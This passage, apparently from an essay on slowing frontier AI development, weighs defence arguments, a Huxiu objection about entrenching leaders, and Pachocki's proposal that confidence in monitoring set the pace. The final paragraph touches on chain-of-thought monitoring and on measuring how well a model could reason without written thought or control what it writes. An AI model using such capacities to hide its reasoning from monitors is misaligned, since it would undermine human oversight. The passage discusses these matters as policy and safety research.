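He thinks the strongest argument against slowing down is that people need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI, for example by fixing weaknesses in critical computer systems before attackers find them. This is a good reason to use existing models for defence, but a weaker reason to quickly train much stronger ones, which could add to the danger they are supposed to prevent. A slowdown could also delay some safety methods, because safety research often depends on progress in capabilities. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became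 possible only when developers built reasoning models.

The Huxiu piece objects that a slowdown would stop countries that are behind from ever catching up, and that shared standards and audits would write the leaders' advantage into law. This is a serious objection to rules that only the richest companies could afford to follow. It is a weaker objection to a slowdown by the leaders alone, which would help their rivals catch up. For the same reason, the leaders are unlikely to slow down for long without an agreement that covers everyone.

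Any such agreement would need a test of when it is safe to continue. Pachocki wants confidence in monitoring to set the pace. OpenAI currently measures how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes, but calls both measures imperfect proxies for how well anyone can monitor the model.
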